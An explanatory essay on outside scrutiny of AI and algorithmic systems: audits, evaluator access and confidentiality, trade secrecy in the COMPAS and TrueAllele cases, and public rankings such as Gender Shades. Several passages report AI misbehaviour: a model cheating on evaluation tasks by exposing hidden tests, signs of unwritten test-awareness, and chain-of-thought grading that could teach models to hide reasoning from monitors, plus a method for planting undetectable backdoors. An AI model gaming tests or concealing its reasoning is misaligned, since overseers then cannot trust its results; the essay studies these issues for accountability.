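# How far organisations should open their AI development to outsiders: self-assessment, third-party review and public disclosure

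## What organisations can show, to whom, and what is at stake

Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence need to know whether their systems make errors, treat people unfairly or can do dangerous things. They usually begin with self-assessment, in which their own staff evaluate the system on the organisation's own terms. In a third-party assessment, a body that neither builds nor uses the system evaluates it. An audit is a third-party assessment that checks claims or practices against a stated standard, though many writers use the word for any outside examination. Public disclosure means releasing information that anyone can read.

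Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have mostly decided for themselves whether to use self-assessment, third-party review or public disclosure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes a system of audits, found that outsiders' access to such models was still at the developer's discretion.

Calling a company "open" or "closed" conflates three questions. The first is what it exposes, which could be a finished model to try out, the model's weights (the numbers adjusted in training that make up the model), the training data, test results, records of incidents, or the reasoning behind a safety decision. The second is who gets to see it, which could be one assessor chosen by the company, a regulator, the people the system affects, or everyone. The third is who decides what the public may read, since an assessor can see a great deal and still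 need the company's permission to write about it.

An organisation can release a model to everyone while keeping some of its work on that model's risks confidential. Anyone can download the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in 2025. But when METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, reviewed OpenAI's paper on the model's risks, OpenAI treated early drafts as confidential.

The outsider's task also matters. Buck, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research who posts under that name, distinguishes generating facts, for example by running tests on a model, from analysing evidence that mostly comes from the company. Buck suspects that outsiders need to generate only a small part of the facts themselves. Buck also asks whether a report states the facts behind its conclusion or amounts to "based on private facts, things look ok". If the facts stay private, readers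 have to trust the assessor's judgement, and they have reason to ask who could edit the report.

### Running the model, opening it and reading the files

With black-box access, outsiders can only send a system inputs and see its outputs, but that is enough to catch faults that a table of scores would hide. METR (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on a set of software tasks in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task the model packed code into a trial submission to expose the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that detailed the expected answer. METR was estimating how long a task the model could complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

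Black-box testing covers only the inputs that somebody thinks to try. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) give the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. A dishonest firm can build in a checker for digital signatures, which are strings that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The model reads part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature. On ordinary applications the check fails and the model behaves as it should. A customer who has paid the firm alters a few details, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that they form a valid signature, and the model approves the loan. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no feasible amount of querying will find even one input on which the doctored model differs from an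 honestly trained one.

White-box access means access to a model's internals, such as its weights and its activations (the values it computes while working on an input). Someone with this access to the bank's model can find the signature checker, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide in this version. The bank is hypothetical, but gaps between outputs and internals also occur in real models. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's study of its own model Mythos Preview. A suspicion of being in a test appeared in the model's written output 0.8% of the time, while tools that read its activations found signs of an unwritten suspicion 6.5% of the time. Apollo tests models for developers and was arguing for more access, but the figures are Anthropic's.

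For some simple kinds of network, Goldwasser and colleagues built a second backdoor that no efficient method can detect, even with access to the weights and training data, because the dishonest firm tampers only with the random numbers used in training. To rule out this backdoor, the bank would have to know how the firm ran the training. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) call access to this kind of information "outside-the-box" access. It covers code, documentation, data, deployment details and the findings of internal evaluations, and can also include help from the developer's staff.

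A mistake at OpenAI shows what such records can reveal. Its reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and the company monitors that text for signs of misbehaviour. Scoring the text during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards some outputs over others, might teach a model to leave out incriminating thoughts, so OpenAI has a policy against it. According to OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, a new automated system found that the company had broken this policy in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. An assessor could not have learned from a model's answers or weights what text the graders had read.

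OpenAI's analysis found no clear harm to its ability to monitor the models. OpenAI had shown a draft to Redwood Research, whose reviewer at first struggled to evaluate key claims. OpenAI then added answers to the most important questions, but left out the scale of the reinforcement learning because it was commercially sensitive. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* calls this the most important fact missing from OpenAI's post. The reviewer still mostly agreed with OpenAI, but said the post would not convince a reader who assumed that the company was selecting its evidence.

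### The case for insiders and the case for outsiders

Both cases appear in the *AI Accountability Policy Report*, published in March 2024 under the Biden administration by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department. NTIA had asked the public for comments in April 2023. The report describes accountability as a chain in which documents, disclosures and access make independent evaluation possible, and the evaluation contributes to consequences such as liability and regulation.

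An organisation's own staff already have the relevant material. They can start before the system is finished, without negotiating a contract, and no secret leaves the building. They may also be franker when nobody outside will read the result. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), a chapter of the report, accepts most of this and adds that internal evaluation was more mature than the independent kind. (Its sources for that last point were the software company Workday and four business associations, among them the US Chamber of Commerce.)

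People who evaluate their own work may be more forgiving than outsiders would be. One commenter told NTIA that letting developers certify their own software was "a clear conflict of interest". Outsiders bring other methods and can see things the staff no longer notice, and the public has more reason to believe them. NTIA judged that self-assessment was unlikely to be enough by itself.

The argument that openness makes self-assessment less frank conflates two audiences, the public and outside assessors. NTIA wrote that pressure to open up to "external scrutiny" could work against rigorous self-examination. The two trade groups it cites, one for software makers and one for insurers, had objected more narrowly to the public disclosure of internal assessments. Their objection is a reason to hesitate before publishing everything. It is a much weaker reason to refuse an assessor who has promised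 confidentiality, although staff who expect any outside reader may well write more guardedly.

NTIA recommended a mix of internal and independent evaluation. Its *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024) says that outside evaluation may be necessary for the riskiest systems and that the law may have to require it. Anthropic recommended mandatory adversarial testing before release, while OpenAI preferred voluntary commitments. Some advocacy groups distrusted the whole approach and warned that regimes built mainly on auditing tend to strengthen the largest firms and overburden small ones.

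### Trade secrets

Assessors and competitors would want to see much of the same information. US federal law gives the owner of such information a remedy if it qualifies as a trade secret. The United States Code's *Definitions* (2021) sets two conditions: the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and it must have economic value because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

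A developer that shows its training methods to an assessor under a confidentiality agreement can still argue that it took reasonable measures to keep them secret. If it publishes them, it permanently loses the secret. A company may therefore be willing to show an assessor something it would never publish. The statute also treats reverse engineering as lawful, which gives developers a reason to limit what outsiders can measure as well as what they can read. For example, evaluators who receive the probabilities a model assigns to words can sometimes work out details of its architecture.

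AI companies could rely on patents, but a patent requires them to publish the invention. The legal blog Written Description (2025) advises that secrecy seems better for code, training data, model architecture and weights, mainly because they are so easy to hide. Wright, a law student writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, notes that much of what gives a company its advantage does not qualify for a patent, including the knowledge of which approaches failed.

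OpenAI was fairly open about its earlier models, as Mondaq's *From open source to secrecy* recounts, but its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 withheld the model's size, training data and training method. OpenAI cited both competition and safety, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each mattered. The safety concern has some substance, because an attacker could use a leaked list of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, whether or not the list was useful to competitors.

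### How outsiders tested models up to mid-2026

Up to mid-2026, the usual arrangement was a short test of a nearly finished model under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's terms in unusual detail. Outside organisations ran their own tests, reviewed OpenAI's methods, or supplied experts who tried the model on problems from their own fields. By default, assessors received models that OpenAI intended to release. Where it judged this necessary, OpenAI also provided versions with fewer safeguards, or the raw chain of thought. It offered to pay every assessor regardless of the results, and some declined.

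Assessors signed non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviewed and approved what they published. It said the purpose was to protect confidential information and check facts. In the contract excerpts it released with the account, confidential information covers much more than trade secrets, including the outputs of unreleased models, the assessor's own work product and the terms of the agreement itself. In one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, and researchers may publish non-commercial work on the version of a model that OpenAI has made generally available. The restrictions are therefore strictest before release, when a warning could still affect the decision.

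Evaluators were also short of time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) compares the time evaluators get with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In three weeks or less, evaluators can usually find obvious weaknesses, but they rarely have time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Longer access, however, ties up the developer's staff and can delay a release, and the model may change so much in the meantime that the evaluators end up testing a version nobody will use.

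METR's October 2025 note on gpt-oss-120b describes one such review in detail. OpenAI was about to release the model's weights, which would let a malicious user train it further for biological or cyber attacks. OpenAI simulated this training and asked METR to review the method. OpenAI would consider only recommendations that were relevant to catastrophic risk, improved the testing, and were feasible within 14 business days. METR's remit did not include whether to release the weights. METR read an early draft of OpenAI's paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts of tests on an earlier model, o4-mini, and then met the researchers.

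METR made 17 recommendations to OpenAI, six of them urgent. OpenAI reported adopting nine, while METR counted eight as implemented, five of them urgent, and the sixth urgent one as partly addressed. METR had asked for clear criteria for deciding when a model's abilities count as "High", the level at which OpenAI considers them dangerous under its own rules. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biological and chemical risks, but it did not share them.

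The review improved the experiments, but METR's public account of how OpenAI responded on the criteria has a gap. METR had referred to differences between the published paper and the earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove the reference, saying that drafts were confidential, and METR did. METR says that its conclusions did not change, but readers cannot compare the two versions to check.

Such removals were fairly routine. Sato, who worked on METR's evaluation of GPT-5, listed what was removed from that report: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato wrote that none of these removals affected the report's conclusions or tone. METR's later report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max carried the same notice that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text.

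In the GPT-5.6 Sol report of June 2026, METR described an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential material and leave judgements about risk alone. METR had made no change that it considered a problem, but OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR called the evaluation "an excellent step forward" but told the public not to rely on it as formal oversight.

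## The COMPAS risk score: a trade secret in a criminal court

Unlike METR, which was free to turn down OpenAI's terms, criminal defendants in Wisconsin had no say over whether a judge saw their COMPAS scores. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) estimates the risk that someone will commit another crime. Its developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), treated the formula as a trade secret and would not tell defendants or judges how it weighed each factor.

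ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, reported in its 2016 investigation *Machine Bias* that the scores drew on 137 questions. Defendants answered some, and the rest came from criminal records. The judge saw three bars on a scale from one to ten, for the risk of reoffending before trial, of reoffending at all and of reoffending violently. Each score reflects how people with a similar record tend to behave, not the probability that this particular person will reoffend. Wisconsin's corrections department warned that a young, unemployed person who was first arrested at an early age and had a history of failing under supervision would score medium or high for violence even with no violent offence on record.

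Northpointe built COMPAS to help corrections staff choose treatment and supervision. Courts then began using it for bail and sentencing, although its developer said he had not designed it for sentencing (Wisconsin State Public Defender, *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing*, 2016).

### Eric Loomis's challenge

The leading case on the formula's secrecy, *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, began with a drive-by shooting. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016) recounts that prosecutors said Loomis drove the car. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and using a vehicle without its owner's consent. The judge's presentence report showed him as high risk on all three COMPAS risk scores. The report also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long.

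The prosecutor used the scores in argument anyway. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. The judge ruled out probation, citing the risk tools, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record. Loomis received consecutive sentences totalling eleven years, six of them in confinement.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing on the ground of due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. In Wisconsin this includes the right to be sentenced on accurate information and to check the report the judge relies on. Loomis argued that he could not check a score without knowing how Northpointe had calculated it. He also objected that the score described a group and that the formula took his sex into account. His expert witness testified that the judge did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or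 California.

Some precedent supported Loomis. In 1977 the US Supreme Court overturned a death sentence that rested partly on a report the defence had not seen. A Wisconsin appeals court later applied the same reasoning to lesser penalties, because nobody is better placed than the defendant to spot an error in such a report.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously rejected the challenge in July 2016. Bradley wrote that Loomis had seen the same document as the judge, and that it listed 21 questions with the answers, including how often police had arrested him (12 times). He could correct wrong answers and offer other evidence that the score was too high.

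This lets the defendant check the inputs but not the calculation. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler has described the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York who found a wrong answer on his COMPAS form after the parole board had turned him down. Because he did not know the weights, he could not show how much the mistake had raised his score.

One reasonable reply is that defendants have never had a full explanation of a sentence. Bradley observed that judges' intuition and officials' habits had long settled many such questions. A score might be an improvement, because researchers can test it against later arrests, while nobody can inspect a judge's intuition. But a judge has to state reasons that a higher court can review, and if one of them is a score from a secret formula, the higher court cannot check how the score was produced.

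Loomis believed that the formula counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said that COMPAS only compared each person with others of the same sex. Because the formula was secret, neither side could prove its version. The court nevertheless concluded that using gender made the scores more accurate, relying on general evidence that men reoffend more often than women.

The court did restrict what judges may do with the scores. They may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and a score may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can safely stay in the community. Judges must give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report with a COMPAS score must also carry written warnings:

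- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have asked whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin.
- Northpointe developed it for corrections decisions, not for sentencing.

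A judge who knows that the formula is secret can't tell from that whether to adjust a score of eight up or down. *Algorithmic Injustice*, a law-journal article on the case, argues that the court failed to protect due process.

Loomis's sentence stood because the trial judge said afterwards that it would have been the same without COMPAS. The Supreme Court agreed that the judge had given the score "little or no weight". That made the case a poor test of secrecy, since there is little need to explain a score that did not affect the sentence. However, the evidence that it had no effect came largely from the judge's own later account.

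Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. At the hearing, the justices kept asking lawyers for both sides how the tool worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief on its history and accuracy, but the court refused it over her dissent. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. The US Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2017.

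### What ProPublica measured from outside

Seven weeks before the ruling, ProPublica had published a test of COMPAS that did not need the formula. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) used public-records law to obtain the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014. They matched the scores with court and jail records by name and date of birth, and checked which defendants the police had arrested for a new offence within two years. They counted a score of five or more as a prediction of reoffending.

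The main comparison covered just over 7,000 people. Overall accuracy was similar for black and white defendants, but the mistakes went in different directions.

| Broward County, figures from Larson and colleagues | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Higher-risk score, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Low-risk score, among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
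| Reoffended, among those with a higher-risk score | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the middle rows that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Northpointe replied that a score meant the same thing whatever the defendant's race. The bottom row broadly supports Northpointe, because people with a higher-risk score reoffended at similar rates in both groups.

### Why both sides could be right

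The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out the relation between these figures in a 2017 paper:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags as higher risk. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool does not flag. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. ProPublica's complaint was mainly about FPR, and Northpointe's defence was about PPV.

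Suppose the tool scores 1,000 people with a base rate of 0.5, and that its PPV is 0.6 and its FNR is 0.4. It flags 60% of the 500 people who will reoffend, or 300. Those 300 must be 60% of everyone it flags, so it flags 500 people in all, including 200 who will not reoffend. Since 500 people in the group will not reoffend, FPR is 200/500, or 40%.

If the base rate is lowered to 0.3 and the tool's PPV and FNR stay the same, 300 of the 1,000 people in the group will reoffend, and the tool flags 180 of them. It flags 300 people in all, 120 of them wrongly. Since 700 people in the group will not reoffend, the FPR is 120/700, or about 17%.

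A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but someone who would not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates and the tool makes mistakes, no formula can equalise the positive predictive value, false negative rate and false positive rate all at once, so publishing the COMPAS code would not have solved this problem.

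The difference in base rates explains only part of the gap in false positive rates in Broward County. With base rates of 51% and 39%, and a PPV of 0.6 and FNR of 0.4 for both groups, the false positive rates would be about 42% and 26%. The actual rates were 45% and 23%. The rest of the gap comes from small differences in PPV and a large one in FNR, since COMPAS missed a far larger share of the white defendants who reoffended.

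Which measure should count is a moral question. A judge deciding how seriously to take a high score will look at positive predictive value (PPV), while a defendant who was never going to reoffend has more reason to care about the false positive rate (FPR). Both measures also count arrests rather than crimes. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, the base rates are distorted, and equal PPV is a weaker defence of COMPAS than it looks.

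### What secrecy left unsettled

Error rates describe results for groups, so they don't show whether the formula gives different scores to two people who differ only in race, or in something closely tied to race. ProPublica tried to test this with a statistical model of the scores. Holding age, sex, criminal history and later offending constant, it estimated that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher-risk score.

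The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and colleagues later objected that ProPublica had needed to guess the form of a hidden formula, and that its model assumed age had a linear effect. Rudin's group partly reconstructed COMPAS from the Broward data and found that the effect of age seemed to be nonlinear, contrary to Northpointe's description. Once they removed this effect, the scores did not necessarily depend on race. Black defendants in the data were younger on average, so a mistake about age could look like an effect of race.

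This weakens ProPublica's accusation but doesn't clear Northpointe. Rudin and her colleagues also lacked many of the inputs, and their curve was an estimate too. According to ProPublica, Northpointe gave it the basics of the formula the night before publication, including that it used education and employment, but not the calculation. With the calculation, either team could have changed one input at a time and seen how the score changed.

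ProPublica had published its data and code, so outsiders could check its analysis. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) showed that the journalists had applied the two-year cut-off only to people who did not reoffend, which gave an overall reoffending rate of 45% instead of about 36%. The error also inflated the positive predictive value, but it barely affected the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still held. Nobody outside Northpointe could check the company's formula in the same way.

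Rudin and her colleagues thought the argument about fairness had distracted people from the simpler demand that courts not use secret formulas at all. They found defendants with long criminal records and low scores, which suggested that wrong data often went into the system unnoticed. They wanted defendants to be able to check the whole calculation.

Openness has drawbacks here as well. A competitor could copy a published formula, and defendants could learn which interview answers lower the score, though they couldn't change their arrest records. The commercial loss matters less if the secret formula adds little accuracy. Abrahamson cited a study by Zhang and colleagues in which a model using four facts (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did. If that holds generally, a state could use a similarly simple formula and explain it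 to everyone it scores.

### Letting the defence read the code

Courts can also order a company to show a trade secret to the other side's experts without making it public. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court considered TrueAllele, a program that calculates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a particular person. Prosecutors had used it to link Corey Pickett to a fatal shooting.

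Cybergenetics, the program's maker, had offered to let the defence look at the code under a non-disclosure agreement that included a $1 million liability for leaks. It also argued that a review had little point, because reading all 170,000 lines would take years and published studies had already validated the program.

The appeals court ordered the company to give the code to the defence's experts under a protective order, which limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. Validation studies, like other black-box tests, can miss a programming mistake that affects only cases nobody tested. This had already happened with a DNA program built for New York City. A defence expert who read its code found that it dropped some data from its calculations without notifying users.

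The judge sets the terms of a protective order, whereas Cybergenetics had written the terms of its own offer. The order also keeps the code secret, which avoids the question of whether forced publication takes a company's property. But the defendant has to find and pay an expert. Pickett still could not read the code himself, and other defendants might learn nothing from the review. Source code also reveals less about a system that learns from data, because much of what the system does depends on its weights.

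A federal judge in Texas treated a secret formula differently in 2017. Houston's school district had used scores from the software company SAS to decide which teachers to dismiss. The scores estimated each teacher's effect on pupils' test results. SAS kept its method secret, the district did not check the scores, and teachers could not reproduce their own. Correcting one teacher's score would have meant rerunning the whole analysis, which could change everyone else's.

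The judge ruled that the teachers' due-process claim could go to trial, but he did not think SAS had to reveal its trade secret. If a public body can't explain its decisions without revealing one, he reasoned, the remedy is to stop making decisions that way. The district settled, agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify, and paid $237,000 in legal fees.

This puts the burden on the organisation that chose the tool, which seems fairer than leaving it with the people the tool scores. Unlike a teacher, a school district can buy a different product or demand better terms from the vendor. But the ruling was preliminary, and the scores had mattered far more to the teachers' jobs than COMPAS had to Loomis's sentence, at least according to his judge.

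### The stalled evidence rule

In 2025 and 2026 the US federal courts considered a general rule for AI evidence. Federal judges already screen expert witnesses under Rule 702, which requires sufficient facts and reliable methods. A party might avoid that test by presenting a program's output through a technician who does not understand how the program works. Proposed Rule 707 would have applied the same standards to the output itself.

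The proposal attracted 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported it without reservation, 27 wanted changes and 27 opposed it, according to Judge Jesse Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). The Justice Department preferred no rule at all and said the problem had not yet appeared in court, but federal public defenders said they were already seeing it. One defender distinguished a plain copy of a phone's contents from the output of an AI tool that goes through the copy to infer who is connected to whom.

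Furman's committee revised the draft so that the party offering AI evidence would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system had reliably produced it. A note to the draft suggests that judges consider whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, whether the opposing party and independent evaluators can get access to it, and whether the opposing party has learned enough about how and why the process works. None of these is a requirement, and even where nobody can explain a result, the draft would let a party rely on validation studies that show a low error rate.

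That would give developers a reason to let outsiders test their systems, but it would not have helped Loomis. The draft covers evidence at trial, and the rules of evidence don't apply at sentencing in Wisconsin or in the federal courts.

On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to seek another round of comment on the revised draft. In June the body above it also took no action and sent the rule back for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that the earliest any version could take effect was more than three years away. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether courts needed this rule or a separate one on deepfakes. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

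## Public rankings by outsiders: Gender Shades and the Foundation Model Transparency Index

Northpointe rejected ProPublica's findings about COMPAS, but other companies have changed their products in response to public criticism. One well-documented case began with *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), a study of software that classifies people in photographs as men or women. *Gender Shades* tested three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ (a service of the Chinese company Megvii), and published the error rates under the companies' names.

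The researchers ran the tests in April and May 2017 without help from the companies. All three offered the software as an online service, so the researchers could submit photographs like any other customer. The documentation did not identify the training data or give accuracy on any standard test. Gebru worked for Microsoft's research arm when the paper came out, and Microsoft's product did best, but the paper gives enough detail for someone else to rebuild the test.

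### What Gender Shades measured

In the two existing collections of faces that Buolamwini and Gebru examined, 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin, so a system could easily score well overall while performing poorly on darker skin. They built a more balanced set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden, all countries where women held a large share of the seats. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a six-point medical scale. The researchers counted the three lightest types as lighter and the other three as darker.

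| Share of faces misclassified, figures from Buolamwini and Gebru | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

A company that reported only the top row could have advertised its product as about 90% accurate. Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the test set but accounted for more than 60% of each product's errors.

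Differences in photo quality might have explained this, since European portraits tended to be sharper than African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and the members of parliament had a wide range of skin types. The pattern held there too, with Microsoft's product misclassifying 24% of darker-skinned women and no one else.

Buolamwini and Gebru had no access to the training data and could not determine what caused the errors. Skin colour itself might matter less than face shapes or styles of dress that were rare in that data.

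### Whether naming the companies made a difference

The researchers sent their paper to the three companies in December 2017, with the company names removed, and published the full version in February 2018. Security researchers follow a similar routine with software flaws. They warn the maker privately, allow some time for a repair, and then tell the public.

All three companies released new versions, IBM after 66 days and the other two after about 190. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which Gender Shades had not covered. The table shows the gap between the highest and lowest group error rates for each product.

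| Gap in percentage points, figures from Raji and Buolamwini | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21 | 2 |
| Face++ | 34 | 4 |
| IBM | 34 | 17 |
| Kairos | no test | 23 |
| Amazon | no test | 31 |

The named companies' products also became more accurate overall, by 6 to 8 percentage points, so the companies did not narrow the gap by making more mistakes elsewhere. Amazon's product misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men, similar to the error rates of IBM's product a year earlier.

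Amazon and Kairos are not a proper control group, because nobody had tested them in 2017. They may have improved just as fast from a worse start, or not at all, and Raji and Buolamwini say that no conclusion can be drawn about the companies' rate of improvement. The companies were also not chosen at random. Raji and Buolamwini picked Amazon because police were using its product, and Kairos partly because it had already responded publicly to Gender Shades, so it had been under some of the same pressure as the companies tested in 2017.

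IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their updates, which is the best evidence that it mattered. It is harder to say how much of the effect came from the publicity. IBM had improved results ready when the study came out, so it must have started work during the private notice period, but it knew that publication was coming. A private warning with no publication date might have achieved less, but the study includes no such case for comparison.

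The products may also have improved less in general use than they did on the test. Because the paper explained how to rebuild the test set, a company could have tuned its product to those faces. The test also covered only guessing someone's sex, which is a different task from recognising who they are. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology later tested 189 face-recognition algorithms and found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

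IBM also tested its new version and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini found 17%. The results differed largely because IBM counted only the answers its software gave with more than 99% confidence, whereas Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer. A customer who had seen only IBM's figure would have thought the software much more accurate than the outside test suggested.

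The push for better data also had a drawback. IBM built a more diverse face dataset from photographs on the image-sharing site Flickr, and the people in them had never agreed to appear in a face-recognition dataset.

### How the transparency index works

Gender Shades was possible because anyone could submit a photograph and check the answer. Outsiders can't discover a model's training data or its developer's safety procedures that way, and mostly depend on what the company tells them. Researchers from Stanford, Princeton, MIT and elsewhere published *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* in October 2023 and have been scoring companies since then on how much they share about their foundation models (large models that can serve many purposes, such as the ones behind ChatGPT). The researchers said they also wanted to get developers to share more.

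The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. In the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), 34 indicators concern what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and money. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its abilities, risks and safeguards, and 36 concern its use after release. One indicator is whether the company discloses its five largest sources of licensed training data, and another is whether it reports serious security incidents.

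Companies can submit a report that covers every indicator. For six companies that did not, the researchers searched public documents themselves, with help from an AI agent. Two researchers then scored each answer separately, agreeing 89% of the time and settling the rest by discussion. Each company had a week to respond to its first score, and many disputed it. They corrected or added to their answers on about 19 indicators on average, and the average score rose by almost ten points.

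| Edition | Developers scored | Average | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 (Meta) | 12 (Amazon) |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 (BigCode, an open research project) | 33 (Adept) |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 (IBM) | 14 (Midjourney and xAI) |

### Which years can be compared

The first two editions used the same 100 indicators, so their scores are the easiest to compare, but the way information was collected changed. In 2023 the researchers gathered what companies had already published, while *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) relied on reports from 14 of the 19 developers the researchers had contacted. Developers used these reports to release new information on 16.6 indicators on average, which explains much of the rise in scores. The public gained from this because the reports are public, but the rise is weaker evidence that companies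 had become more open in what they publish without being asked.

The drop from 58 to 41 is much harder to interpret. For 2025 the researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged, reworked 36, making several of them stricter, and added 55. They also scored a different set of companies. Four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged about 22 points, while BigCode, the top scorer of 2024, was no longer in the sample. Among the nine companies with scores in both years, the average fell by only about six points, though IBM rose by 31 and Writer, which sells models to businesses, by 16.

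Specific disclosures are a better guide than the averages, and some disappeared. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named none in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta published a technical report on Llama 2 but not on Llama 4, and its score fell from 60 to 31. Mistral's score fell further, by 37 points, but the researchers had switched from assessing a model that anyone could download to assessing a closed one.

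Companies also became less willing to take part. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's summary of the results, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia declined and received no score. One company said it was too busy, and another said it did not see itself as an AI developer. The researchers scored some important companies anyway, but the pressure on the others is weak as long as they can avoid a bad ranking by declining.

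The index's effect on companies' behaviour is therefore less clear than that of Gender Shades. Amazon's score rose from 12 to 39 between 2023 and 2025, while Meta's fell from 54 to 31. The five large developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a very low score but see little benefit in a very high one. The clearest effects are small. Some companies responded to the index by describing for the first time how they protect their model weights from theft, and by 2025 eight of the thirteen companies had described this.

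### What companies disclose least

Companies scored lowest on training data, earning an average of 15% of the possible points on the five indicators about its size, contents and availability. Eight of the thirteen earned none. They did little better on how people use their models (25%) or on the computing power used in training (26%). Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data.

No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the questions it used to test its model. If the training data included those questions, a high score may partly reflect memorised answers, and readers can't tell how much. Twelve of the thirteen companies published tests of what their models could do, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Wan and colleagues point out that good ability results help to sell a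 product, while publishing a risk could help someone sue the company.

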